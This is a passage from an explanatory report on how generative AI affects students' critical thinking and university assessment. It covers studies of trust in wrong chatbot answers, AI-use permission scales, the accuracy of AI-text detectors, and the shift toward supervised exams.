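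The 80% makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. People working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot. Some of those who "followed" it would therefore have made the same mistake without it. A better measure is how much the wrong answers lowered accuracy, which was 45.8% for people working alone and 31.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong. If this affected only the 52.8% of questions on which people consulted it, then the loss on those questions was

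(45.8 − 31.5)/0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

So bad advice made roughly one in four answers wrong. This is still a large effect for riddles that most people could check with a little arithmetic.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who said they trusted AI followed more of its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

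In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without pay or feedback. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their scores, from 64% correct without it to 46% when it was set to be wrong.

A graded essay gives students a similar incentive, but the lecturer's feedback is usually not immediate and may take weeks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters. People answered two-choice questions about topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer in the early conversations with some people, and always argued for the wrong answer with others.

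People who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon adjusted, going along with the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier check had averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, so most people knew too little to challenge the chatbot much. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been confident of their original answer.

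Wording seems to have mattered too. A conversation with the chatbot persuaded people much more than a bare statement that the AI's answer was A. Of the persuaders' tactics, flattery was most closely associated with success.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible, and nobody had warned their participants that the chatbot would be wrong half the time. An ordinary chatbot today would get nearly all of these riddles right, so the experiments show how people behave when AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. They also can't show that people stopped thinking, because someone who checked an answer carefully and made the same mistake would count as having followed it. But students can't learn from a chatbot's answers when to trust them if nobody ever says which ones were wrong.

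### Brain recordings and "metacognitive laziness"

The best-known evidence that AI users think less comes from brain recordings. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays while wearing electrodes on their heads. For three sessions, one group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used no tools. In a fourth session, with only 18 people, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written unaided used it.

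The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while they wrote. They also remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them. When they later wrote without ChatGPT, their connectivity did not fully recover. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that prolonged use may impair learning, and they called the accumulated harm "cognitive debt".

*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the study's sample was too small for the number of comparisons the researchers made. With enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The comment also points out that the original paper reports in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, and reports the opposite in another.

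A more basic weakness of the fourth session is that the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the other group had already done so three times. A difference between them might reflect that practice rather than harm from ChatGPT.

Connectivity measures how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related, not how well someone reasons. A person who pastes in a paragraph has less to plan and remember than one who composes it, so their brain activity should differ, but that difference doesn't show that their ability to think has declined. Lower activity can also be a sign of skill, because practised people often need less effort for the same task. The memory results are easier to interpret and fit the research on recall, but the study didn't test critical thinking.

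In another study, Yizhou Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 117 university students to revise an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing tools or no extra help, and looked at what they did while revising. The ChatGPT group's essays improved the most, but these students did not learn more about the subject than the others or apply what they had learned any better.

Fan and colleagues warned of "metacognitive laziness", in which students leave the monitoring of their work to AI. According to Choudhuri and colleagues' summary of the study, students using ChatGPT relied less on their source material when progress felt effortless. That would be a concern in a history course, where students need the sources to discover the chatbot's errors. But they learned about as much as the other students, so the study is better evidence that a polished essay can hide a lack of checking than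 that AI damages the ability to check.

### Testing critical thinking over time

A more direct study would give students an established critical-thinking test, let a randomly chosen half use AI for a year, and then retest everyone without AI. None of the surveys and experiments described above used this design.

*Dual nature of GenAI* (Bendl, Krajňáková and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies of AI's effects on critical thinking and problem-solving, found in an April 2025 search. Of the 139 studies on critical thinking, 67 reported only benefits, 33 only harm and 39 both. The count favours AI, but most of the studies asked people for their impressions at a single point in time. Few used standardised tests or followed students for long, and the review did not give better studies more weight. Many examined carefully planned lessons rather than students working alone.

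### Does thinking move from producing to verifying?

A more hopeful view is that AI shifts critical thinking to different tasks without reducing it. Lee and colleagues found that workers spent less effort gathering information, solving problems and drafting, and more effort verifying AI's answers, fitting them into their work and guiding the tool. One nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, then did the part that required judgement, which was checking it against her hospital's guidelines.

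Much of critical thinking has always been judging other people's work. Editors and lecturers do it every day, and people who take the Watson-Glaser test evaluate arguments rather than write them. If AI writes most first drafts in the jobs students will enter, practice finding the flaws in a draft may be more useful than practice writing one.

However, the nurse knew which guidelines to consult and what a diabetic patient needs to know, and she had probably learned much of this by doing the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation" that when machines take over routine work and leave people to handle the exceptions, people lose the practice that prepared them for the exceptions. A student who starts with AI may never get that practice. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, for instance, the developers who had used AI fell furthest behind the others in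 finding errors in code.

People can still verify some work that they couldn't have produced. A reader can spot a contradiction in a novel without being able to write a novel. Students might also learn to find errors by practising on flawed work, provided someone tells them afterwards which flaws they missed. The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that feedback helps, but participants may have learned only whether to trust a particular chatbot, which is much easier than learning to see what is wrong with an argument.

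Checking AI's answers also becomes harder to practise as AI improves. Suppose a chatbot gets one physics problem in fifty wrong, as the best agent did on the research calculations, and a student needs ten minutes to check each answer. The student would spend more than eight hours, on average, to find one error, and most students would give up long before that. A teacher could plant more errors, but students who know the errors are there have a reason to look that they lack in ordinary use.

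Researchers could test whether students can learn verification without writing essays themselves. One group would write essays while another spent the same time criticising AI-written ones, and both would then try to find the weaknesses in a new essay. But *Cognitive Crutch or Cognitive Coach?* (Toha and Bernroider, 2026), a review of research on AI and critical thinking in universities, found that studies rarely measure verification directly.

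Until someone runs such a trial, it seems risky to let students skip producing their own work altogether, particularly in subjects where an answer can be weak without being false. A history student who has never had to defend a thesis might confirm every date and quotation in a chatbot's essay on the Reformation but not notice that the towns' wealth would explain the evidence just as well as their printing presses.

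## Rules, disclosure and detection software

The easiest way for a university to respond to AI is to keep the essay as it is and tell students how much AI they may use. It can then ask them to declare their use, and buy software to catch those who don't. Lecturers don't have to redesign their assignments, but this approach works only if students follow the rules or the university can tell when they haven't.

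### Permission scales

Some schools and universities label each assignment like a traffic light. Red means no AI, green means students may use it freely, and amber covers everything in between. The AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues first published in 2023, divides the range into five levels. Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, changed every level:

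| Level | Original scale | Revised scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | No AI, and only under supervision |
| 2 | AI for ideas and structure, but no AI text in the final work | AI for planning, in a task designed to assess how students develop ideas |
| 3 | AI for editing, with the student's unedited work attached | AI for drafting, which the student evaluates and revises |
| 4 | AI completes set parts of the task and the student evaluates them | AI throughout, with marks for how well the student directs it |
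| 5 | AI throughout, with no need to say where | Students and teachers invent new uses of AI |

Under the original level 2, the history student could ask a chatbot for a thesis and an outline but had to write every sentence. A lecturer reading the essay couldn't tell whether the student had done so. Perkins and colleagues made several of their changes for this reason. For example, they no longer ask students to attach their unedited work, because nobody could verify that it was genuine.

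### Rules that nobody can enforce

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (*Talk is cheap*, 2025) distinguish discursive changes to an assessment, which only give students instructions, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. Writing "no AI" at the top of an essay question is discursive, while having students write the essay in a supervised room is structural. They argue that traffic-light schemes create an "enforcement illusion". Drivers stop at a red light partly because the police may fine them, but a student who ignores a red label on an essay will usually get away with it. A label that students can ignore doesn't make the essay a more valid assessment.

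Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, lists three assumptions that, according to the objection, these schemes make: that students understand the rules, that they follow them and that staff can check. The rules are hardest to understand in the middle of a scale. Bassett (2026), in *Blinded by the (traffic) lights*, complains that the same piece of work can satisfy one level and violate the next. Suppose a chatbot's outline includes the point that towns with presses were also richer, and the student puts that point in their own words. It is unclear whether the student has used AI for structure, which the original level 2 allowed, or for content, which it didn't.

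There is good evidence that requiring people to sign a statement that they haven't used AI doesn't ensure that they comply. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% of them still submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mostly AI-written. Applicants competing for places may be more tempted to use AI than students writing an ordinary essay, but these essays were supposed to be about the applicants' own lives and motives, which one might expect people to write about without AI.

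Asking students to disclose their AI use has the same weakness, and it can also penalise honesty. Perkins and colleagues cite research in which students were reluctant to declare AI use even when it was allowed. Their reluctance may be justified, since admissions staff in the study by Isley and colleagues gave lower ratings to essays they suspected AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality.

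### What rules can still do

In *How (not) to use the AIAS*, Furze (2025) replies that he and his co-authors offer the scale as a guide to designing assessments, not as a security tool. He agrees that showing students a level and hoping they comply provides no security. Teachers are supposed to choose a level and then change the task, the evidence they collect and the marking criteria to fit it. In one of the scale's examples, film students may use AI to help produce a storyboard, and the teacher assesses their understanding of pacing and shot order. Furze's defence is fair, but he concedes most of the objection, because redesigning a task is a structural change.

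Carrigan defends the rules themselves. He thinks most students start out wanting to learn and to follow the rules, so clear expectations help them do both. Rules also give teachers and students a reason to talk about AI, and they make misconduct cases more precise. Structural change may take years. Carrigan, who ran a large master's programme, also doubts that universities can closely follow how each student works in large classes.

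Many students don't know the rules. Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026), a blog post by the regulator of school qualifications in England, warns that some pupils may be about to submit coursework without having discussed with their teacher what use of AI is acceptable. Perkins and colleagues cite a pilot of their scale at a university in Vietnam as early evidence that it reduces misconduct, though they call for more research. However, misconduct can fall simply because a scale permits uses of AI that used to break the rules.

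### How detectors work

When a plagiarism checker finds a copied passage, a lecturer can compare it with the source. A chatbot writes new text each time, so an AI detector has no source to show. It looks for subtle stylistic patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing, and gives a score. GPTZero, for example, estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely of the three. Turnitin, which many universities use, estimates how much of a submission AI wrote.

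Detectors can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Raising the score needed to flag text protects honest students but lets more AI writing through. In *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin told Times Higher Education that it accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives under 1%.

The best AI detectors are now better than their reputation. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. The research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on AI passages and 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports the results in *AI text detectors struggle when language models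 mimic an author's style*. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used the abstracts (short summaries) of 306 academic papers from 2013–2015, along with new abstracts that AI wrote from the same papers. Isley and colleagues could check for false positives by running the detector on application essays from before ChatGPT.

| Test | Detector | Human writing flagged | Plain AI writing missed |
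|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0.7% or less |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% or less |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.7% or less |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 2.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 15.7% |
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.1–0.3% | Not measured |

### Disguised and edited text

The last column applies only to students who hand in what the chatbot wrote. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a small test with 49 texts by the model DeepSeek. GPTZero detected 94% of the original texts, 82% after ordinary paraphrasing and 52% after a tool had reworded them to sound human.

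Karr and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a stronger "humanizer", a program sold for evading detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged 4% or less of them. The researchers didn't check whether the reworded abstracts still made sense, so a student who uses such a program might escape detection but get a lower mark.

Honest students who use AI to polish their writing run a greater risk. When Karr and colleagues had AI improve the prose of the human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. The AI could rewrite whole sentences, not just correct grammar, but the ideas were still the original author's. Turnitin had a similar problem when Lucky Atamhenwan tested it on 81 essays, Times Higher Education reports. It flagged none of the fully human essays, but it tended to overstate AI's share where AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and understated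 it where AI had written 70% or more.

### Writers using a second language

Much of the worry about fairness goes back to a 2023 study, mentioned in Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* still argues that software is more likely to mistake international students' writing for AI output.

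Isley and colleagues found that, among applicants to a competitive graduate programme, GPTZero's false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English language test, than for others. These applicants' English was probably better than that of many first-year students, and other detectors may do worse. But the 2023 finding of bias is no longer a good guide to the best detectors.

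International students may still face more accusations, because more of them use AI. In 2025 the detector flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Some of those flagged may have used AI only to translate or polish their own ideas, and a detector can't distinguish them from applicants who had AI invent the whole essay. Even if detectors improve, the university will have to decide whether this help should count as cheating.

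### How many flagged students are innocent?

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| AI essays among the 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 8 | 95% |
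| 20 | 16 | About 10 | 62% |

If *p* is the share of essays that AI wrote, the last column is

0.80*p* / (0.80*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. But the second row has 980 honest essays that it could wrongly flag and only 20 AI essays for it to find, so more than a third of the flagged students are innocent. A lecturer who sees a flag doesn't know which row describes their course.

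A lower false-positive rate makes flags much more reliable. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag only about one honest student in the second row, and 94% of its flags would be correct. Humanizers make flags less reliable. If all 200 students in the first row used one and the detector caught only 4% of their essays, it would flag eight guilty students and eight innocent ones.

The risk of a false positive also adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who submits 30 of them has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 3%. These figures assume the errors are independent, but they may not be, because a student whose style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly.

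### Can markers tell?

In a study published in 2024, markers at the University of Reading failed to flag 94% of AI-written exam answers, although lecturers often think they can recognise AI writing. Peter Scarfe and colleagues had slipped the answers into psychology exams that students took at home, without telling the markers. Jisc, which advises British universities on technology, quotes the study's finding that the AI answers scored on average just over half a classification boundary higher than students' work, or roughly five marks out of 100.

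Training markers helps them catch more AI work, but it also leads them to wrongly suspect more students. The Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* describes a 2024 study in which 43 markers graded answers to 59 questions. They marked five student answers and three AI answers per question, took a short online course on spotting AI, and then marked another eight. After the course, they caught considerably more AI answers but wrongly suspected many more students. Some said they had started to see signs of AI everywhere.

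Mellor reports in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* that the signs of AI use included superficial answers that drifted from the question. Weaker students often write such answers too, so students who were already struggling were most at risk of a false accusation. NCFE, the awarding body that funded the study, suggests in *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* offering help with study skills before starting any misconduct process, whether or not AI wrote the answer.

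Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to the detector. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That is too unreliable to justify an accusation, but suspicion alone can still affect a decision. The programme didn't screen essays for AI, yet applicants were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to get in for each AI-written essay they submitted, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics. Some unmeasured difference between applicants could explain this. If the officers did mark down essays that seemed artificial, they probably penalised some honest applicants too, who had no chance to defend themselves.

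### What the regulators say

*Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*, by Ofqual's chief regulator, reports that pupils lost an entire GCSE or A level (the qualifications English pupils usually take at 16 and 18) in 1,125 cases in 2025, and lost marks in nearly 2,000. These figures cover every kind of malpractice, though Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) repeats them in a warning to schools about AI. Almost half of the roughly 5,000 cases a year involve phones or other devices in exam halls. Bauckham describes the number of detected AI cases as relatively low, and says teachers worry about how much misuse goes undetected.

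Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards to treat detection software as one source of evidence, never as proof by itself. If nothing else adequately reduces the risk, a board may need to remove or replace the assessment. The Office for Students is more doubtful about detection at universities, saying that the tools do not consistently and reliably identify AI use and that a university usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed its AI policy.

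The first of these judgements is too harsh on the best detectors when students submit unedited AI text. The second is harder to dispute, because a policy might allow AI for planning but not for drafting, and a detector's score can't show at which stage a student used it.

### Honesty and learning

Detection software can make careless cheating riskier. The better detectors now have a good chance of flagging an essay pasted from a chatbot, and disguising the text takes some effort and may make the writing worse. A flag can also give a lecturer reason to ask the student to explain the essay or show earlier drafts. Honest students might feel less pressure to have AI do their work if they thought classmates who did so would be caught.

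But even a detector that never made a mistake would pass an essay that the history student wrote from a chatbot's outline, because the student wrote the words, even though the argument came from the chatbot.

A program that recorded every use of AI would catch this student, but it would also flag a classmate who used AI only for explanations. If the university punished both students, it would discourage the kind of use that helped students learn in the Middlebury experiment.

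Students who give up AI can still avoid the work by copying from a website, paying a ghostwriter or writing a thin essay the night before. Perfect detection would probably lead some of them to do more of their own work, since it would remove the easiest alternative. Those students would learn more, but only by reading the historians and testing a thesis against them, which has to happen before a detector checks the essay.

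## Supervised exams and the division of assessment into secure and open work

A university that can't reliably detect AI in finished work can keep it out of the room where students do the work. If the history student answers a question about the Reformation in an exam hall, without a phone and with invigilators watching, the lecturer can be fairly sure who did the thinking. But some kinds of thinking take longer than a three-hour exam allows. Several universities are therefore dividing assessment into a few supervised tasks, used to certify what students can do, and a larger number of unsupervised ones in which students may use AI.

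### What an exam restores and what it leaves out

An exam mark is evidence of what a student can do unaided. A history student, for example, has to remember what historians claimed, choose the relevant evidence and organise it into an argument. At Brown, only a supervised final showed how little of the course many students could do alone.

The exam doesn't show whether a student can find an article that isn't on the reading list, or would abandon a thesis days into the work because of it. It rewards students who settle on a thesis in the first ten minutes, since they have little time to start again. Testing specialists call this fault construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test leaves out part of the skill it is meant to measure. Another fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the skill affects the mark, such as slow handwriting or panic in an exam, or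 a chatbot that wrote the whole essay in unsupervised coursework. A lecturer who replaces the essay with an exam removes the chatbot's contribution to the mark, but also stops measuring research and revision.

### Two lanes at the University of Sydney

The University of Sydney, in *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, sorts every assessed task into one of two lanes:

| | Secure (lane 1) | Open (lane 2) |
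|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Certify what students have learned | Help students learn |
| Planned | Mainly across the whole degree | Mainly within each unit |
| Conditions | In person, supervised | Unsecured |
| AI | The examiner decides | Allowed, with teachers' support |
| Examples | Exams, tests, supervised practical work, placements | Essays, data analysis, practice quizzes, dissertations |

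Lecturers are not allowed to ban or restrict AI in open tasks, so they no longer have to write rules they can't enforce. Secure tasks can also allow AI. An examiner could, for instance, let everyone in the room use the same chatbot. Lecturers can also combine open and secure tasks. For example, a student might prepare a presentation with AI and then answer questions about it in person.

Other universities have adapted the idea. The Office for Students reports that Bath requires each assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free environment or to be designed on the assumption that students will use AI. Under its *Core principles*, Australian Catholic University counts some online assessments as secure if a person or software supervises them. Sydney requires in-person supervision, partly because AI avatars on a screen are already hard to tell from real students.

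Supervisors at the University of Sydney now have to watch for smart glasses, rings and earpieces as well as phones. The university considers this level of supervision too costly and intrusive for every task in every unit (a single course within a degree), so it wants to place secure tasks at a few important points in the degree.

Most marks at the University of Sydney came from insecure assessment. In *Program level assessment design and the two-lane approach* (2024), the university listed the average weight of each kind of assessment in its units and judged how secure each was. Take-home assignments carried 40.8% of the marks and supervised exams 12.5%. Across the whole list, clearly secure tasks carried only 14.5% of the marks, insecure tasks 67.5%, and tasks of unclear security 18%. In a unit with these average weights, a student like the one in the earlier break-even calculation would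 gain marks by delegating work to AI.

The university worries that nobody had planned where in a degree secure work falls, though it doesn't regard the small share of this work as a problem in itself. In its flexible degrees, students can choose among many units and graduate once they have enough credit, so one student might take several supervised exams and another hardly any. The university concluded that these degrees probably didn't comply with Australian standards, because it couldn't show that every graduate had learned what the degree promised.

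### How the lanes fit together in a degree

A University of Sydney presentation gives the example of a graduate certificate in educational studies with four units. The secure tasks are conversations with an examiner, and each is a hurdle that students must pass whatever their other marks. In the open tasks, students choose from a set of options and acknowledge their use of AI.

A longer degree needs more planning. Sydney suggests placing secure tasks in units that every student takes, or in a final unit that draws the degree together. Here is how an invented history degree might do this:

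| Point in the degree | Open work before it | Secure task |
|---|---|---|
| End of first year | Short essays and quizzes | Three-hour exam with unfamiliar historical sources |
| End of second year | Longer essays, with AI for research and criticism | One-day supervised essay, with books and handwritten notes |
| Before graduation | Dissertation | Questions in person about the dissertation |

The student would still write many essays, but most of those essays would no longer have to serve as evidence of the student's ability for employers. Brunel University in London reported that planning assessment across whole degrees cut its summative assessment burden by two-thirds.

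If the exam is a hurdle with a pass mark of 50, the student who would have scored 60 in it but gets 48 after delegating the coursework fails, however much the coursework counts. But a student who would have scored 75 falls to 60 and still passes. Hurdles therefore protect a minimum standard but give stronger students less reason than weaker ones to do their own work. The University of Melbourne's *Secure assessment* describes an alternative where secure tasks must normally make up half of the assessment in each subject. At that weight, delegating the coursework still lowers the first student's overall result by less than one mark.

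### What regulators have asked for

Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency has pushed universities in this direction. Its *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) said that trustworthy judgements about students require several kinds of assessment, and that students should also learn to use AI. In 2024 the agency asked every institution for a plan to deal with AI's risks to its awards.

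*Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge and Bearman, 2025), a guide published by TEQSA, offers three ways to carry out such a plan. A university can secure learning across the whole degree, secure it in every subject, or combine the two. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* quotes the guide as calling the whole-degree route "ambitious but achievable". Securing every subject means setting at least one secure task in each, which fits how most universities already organise teaching.

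In England, the Office for Students issued guidance on 11 November 2026 alongside its research with Advance HE. McVitty (2026) writes in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education* that the regulator expects assessment to validate students' own knowledge and skills, and assumes that secure assessment will usually do this best. It suggests exams, presentations, performances and practical tests, but doesn't require any of them. It also supports tasks that build in AI, if universities design them carefully.

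Many British universities had been using insecure exams. Exams moved online during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and many stayed there. In 2024, 78% of 120 UK universities that received freedom of information requests relied on remote online exams for summative assessment. The figure comes from a report by Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, for the think tank Policy Exchange, cited in Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). Only 10% of institutions used online invigilation for all such exams, and 70% planned to keep using unsupervised ones, which are timed but no more secure than a take-home essay. The 78% doesn't show how many marks are at risk, since a university with one remote exam may count the same as one with hundreds, but 55% of students said they had taken one.

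Earlier reforms removed most coursework in schools, so Ofqual has less of it to worry about. Essays still make up 20% of history and English A levels. Booth (2026), in *Scrapping essays over AI fears ‘never off the table’, says Ofqual boss*, reports that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, might remove these essays in some cases. He also mentioned alternatives for those who consider research an important part of learning, such as teacher reviews of the work at checkpoints. By July he was promising "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in new and reformed qualifications, according to Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

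### The case against going back to exams

A week after the Office for Students issued its guidance, Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said a wholesale return to in-person exams would be "the worst thing we could do". She was disappointed that the regulator had even mentioned in-person exams as a possibly secure method. She thinks going "analogue" tests students' skills poorly, according to the summary of her view in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026).

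Turner (2026) reports a reply from Josh Freeman of the Office for Students, who said the regulator sets a framework and doesn't tell universities exactly what to do. The article's headline, *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams*, names the wrong regulator. On fairness, Freeman added that students who can pay for better AI may get better grades for unsupervised work. His reply addresses the fear of compulsory exams but not Coate's other complaint, because a secure exam can still test the wrong thing.

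Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London, makes that complaint more precisely. She calls exams one useful instrument, but says that universities relying on them alone would certify students for working without tools they will use every day. *What's a good exam in the AI era?* (Pozniak, 2026) reports her view alongside that of Alex Scharaschkin, head of assessment research at the exam board AQA, who points out that the less students know, the less they can safely hand over to AI. This is a good reason to test knowledge without AI, though not to test only that. Two professional bodies for accountants, ACCA and ICAEW, seem to agree with him, as they still assess candidates mainly by exam (HEPI, *Rethinking Exams in the Age of AI*, 2025).

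Chris Rust objects mainly to how people have read the guidance. In *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (2026), he imagines lecturers cheering at having no more coursework to mark. He points out that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once, about exams at Melbourne, and he doesn't want universities to make assessment AI-proof by undoing decades of reform. Rust is right about the text, but a department short of money may find an old-fashioned exam the cheapest way to comply. McVitty complains that universities have had to respond to AI without a roadmap and with little money to invest, and need more help working out how to do it.

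### Whether timed exams measure critical thinking

A timed exam can test some critical thinking. The CLA+ and the Halpern assessment do this in an hour or two by giving people something to judge. Similarly, the Advanced Placement exam in US history gives pupils an hour to read seven historical documents and write an argument that uses them. An examiner could write such a question about the Reformation, include a document reporting that towns with presses were also richer, and see which pupils noticed why that mattered.

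Many exam questions don't require this. In a 2017 study, the education researcher Mark Smith asked 27 American high school students to think aloud while answering multiple-choice questions that were supposed to measure historical thinking. The students mostly used recall, reading comprehension and test-taking tricks. The study was small and covered only multiple choice, but it shows that a question meant to test a skill can fail to test it.

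Essay questions let students develop an argument, but they are harder to mark consistently. In a 2018 analysis of GCSEs and A levels, Ofqual estimated that a typical history candidate had about a 56% chance of receiving the grade that senior examiners would have given, compared with 96% in mathematics. Assessment should therefore not rely too much on one exam, though coursework essays have the same weakness and are not preferable on these grounds.

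Students can also prepare for an exam without thinking much. If the same question about the printing press comes up every year, a student can have AI write a model answer and memorise it. A 2025 HEPI report (covered in Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments*) warned universities about predictable closed-book exams for this reason. Including unfamiliar sources in the exam makes it harder to rely on a memorised answer.

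Teachers adapt to exams too. In 2007, the education researcher Wayne Au reviewed 49 studies of high-stakes testing and found that teachers usually narrowed their teaching to what was tested and broke it into disconnected pieces. In a minority of cases, though, a test led them to cover more material and connect it better. If an exam requires students to weigh sources, teaching to it should at least include some practice at doing so.

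### Open books and more time

Letting students bring books into the exam reduces the reward for memorising. A systematic review of 37 studies by Steven Durning and colleagues (2016) found too little evidence to recommend using only open-book or only closed-book exams. Open-book exams may also lead students to prepare less. Pooja Agarwal and Henry Roediger (2011) found that students who expected an open-book test did worse on a later closed-book one. The history student might read less carefully if they expected to have the books on the desk, and then spend the exam searching for a passage.

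Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues argued in 2020 that strict time limits make tests less valid and less fair, because people who work fast don't necessarily know more. A one-day supervised essay would give students time to read, change their minds and revise, but not to spend weeks searching for sources.

England has tried something like this on a large scale. From 2009, many GCSE courses replaced coursework with controlled assessment, in which pupils could do research under light supervision but wrote up their work in class under stricter supervision. Ofqual's 2013 review found that it took up teaching time and didn't always test the intended skills. Most of it later disappeared. This history suggests that ordinary schools can supervise written work, but that doing so leaves less time for teaching.

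### Cost and disability

In 2024, students at Sydney made more than 2.2 million submissions, of which about 290,000 were clearly secure exams and tests. Supervising every submission would require more than seven times as many supervised sittings, even without allowing for the extra time an essay takes. The university thinks this would overwhelm staff and students and push out the work that helps students learn.

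The two-lane approach may also disadvantage disabled students. *The off-ramp*, a Substack post by themindfile, argues that it will roll back inclusion because only secure tasks will count as evidence for a degree. Sydney wants open tasks to suit as many students as possible without individual adjustments. That does little for a student with a fluctuating illness who writes good essays over a fortnight but is ill on the day of the exam.

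Universities can, however, adapt supervised exams for disabled students by offering a separate room, extra time, a keyboard or another date, and an examiner at Sydney could permit an AI tool that helps a student with reading. These arrangements cost money, and extra time won't help a student whose difficulty is pain or severe anxiety. But keeping every essay unsupervised doesn't solve the problem either, because disabled students are also harmed if employers stop trusting coursework marks.

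### Sound marks without practice

The best reason to doubt that exams are enough comes from the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied. Pupils there faced monthly closed-book exams and decisive entrance exams, yet most of those who used AI seem to have had it do at least some of their homework.

The exams measured the losses that homework marks hid, but they didn't make the pupils practise. An exam can therefore keep marks valid without ensuring that students do the work they learn from.

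Exams may still deter some pupils from delegating. Every pupil in the study took exams, so there was no comparison group to show whether pupils might have delegated even more without them. In the experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who expected a test lost almost nothing by offloading. But they took that test in the same session, on the pictures they had just copied, whereas a pupil who delegates a day's algebra has weeks before the next exam, which will also cover many other things.

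Some pupils may not have noticed that delegating homework to AI lowered their marks, because nobody can see the mark they would otherwise have got. Others may never have wanted to do the homework, with or without AI. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a study of students, finds that the gap between submitting work and understanding it existed before AI, and that assessment design is widening it.

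Two-lane degrees could make the delay longer. In the invented history degree, a student who has AI write every open essay from October would not face a secure task until June. Under TEQSA's subject-by-subject route, they might face one at the end of the semester, but even a month's delay was too long for many pupils in China. A few well-placed exams may be enough for a university to certify its graduates, but students may need much more frequent checks to keep practising.

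### Bringing the test closer to the work

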